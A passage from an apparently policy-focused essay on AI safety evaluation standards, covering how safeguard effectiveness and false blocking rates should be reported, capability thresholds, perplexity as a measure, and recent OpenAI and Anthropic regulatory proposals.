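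The first recommendation prevents a developer from getting a good result by blocking everything. Suppose 10 of 10,000 biology questions are harmful. Safeguard A blocks 99% of the harmful questions and 8% of the harmless ones, or about 800 harmless questions. Safeguard B blocks 95% of the harmful questions and 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 50. B lets slightly more harm through, and a developer could reasonably prefer A for a very dangerous model and B for a weaker one.

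The third recommendation addresses a gap in system cards. A company may sell the same model through a chat product with strict filters, an API with weaker ones and a special programme for scientists. A test result from the chat product would be weak evidence about the other two.

The proposal also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would show whether a particular service's protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker. These would be more useful to regulators than a statement that safeguards were applied. But combining several results into one level involves the same choices as Concordia's risk index, so developers should publish the separate results too. According to the proposal, current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring after release.

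Developers would still need capability tests under common safeguard standards. They have to measure uplift to follow the fourth recommendation, and to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough, they need some idea of what an attacker would gain by defeating it.

### Which agreement has to come first

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared standards built on successive capability thresholds. Developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each threshold. The first would focus on whether people can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations.

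Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it gives probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *N* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A lower perplexity means better prediction, but perplexities aren't directly comparable when models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a 25% probability. Model A treats the word as one token and has a perplexity of 4. Model B splits it into two tokens, gives each a 50% probability and has a perplexity of 2, even though its prediction is no better. Measuring per character would fix this, but the companies would also have to use the same text and keep it out of training data.

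Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites TechCrunch for this and adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. Because perplexity measures general ability, it could at most indicate when a model needs tests for biological or cyber risks.

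Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his own proposals the same day. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei wants government-approved testing and a law against training or deploying increasingly capable models unless they meet safety standards matched to their capabilities. Such a law would give test results the legal consequences they now lack, but legislators would still have to choose the standards.

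Common thresholds could start from the amount of harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposes blocking models only if they threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53 uses the same figures in its definition of catastrophic risk, but lets large developers define their own capability thresholds. Even with a common harm threshold, developers would still need to determine whether a model that solves 60% of a cyber suite could cause harm on that scale.

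There is a good case for settling thresholds before designing tests. Test designers would know which skills to measure and could concentrate questions around the level where a decision changes. Companies would also find it harder to bargain for a lenient threshold before they knew their scores. However, the companies have already agreed on much of the wording, and further discussion of what "significant" means is unlikely to produce a sensible number without shared data.

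The best next step therefore seems to be a common test of the two risks that already concern all the companies, which are help to less skilled attackers and autonomous attacks. After perhaps a year of results, companies and regulators could agree on a provisional score that triggers a fuller assessment. This would commit them to less than a common release threshold would. The EU's "similarly safe" rule also avoids fixing an absolute limit, by comparing a model with a reference.

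The fuller assessment should have a deadline and an outcome. A developer whose model scored above the agreed level might have 20 working days to tell the regulator whether the model had crossed the company's own threshold, which baseline and standard of proof the company had used, and what safeguards it would add. In the invented example, Amazon could still conclude that the model added little to public tools, but it would have to defend that conclusion to a regulator that could see how OpenAI had interpreted the same results differently.

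A developer can already report how often its filters fail and how often they block legitimate scientists, and it can strengthen weak protections without knowing exactly where a common threshold will be.
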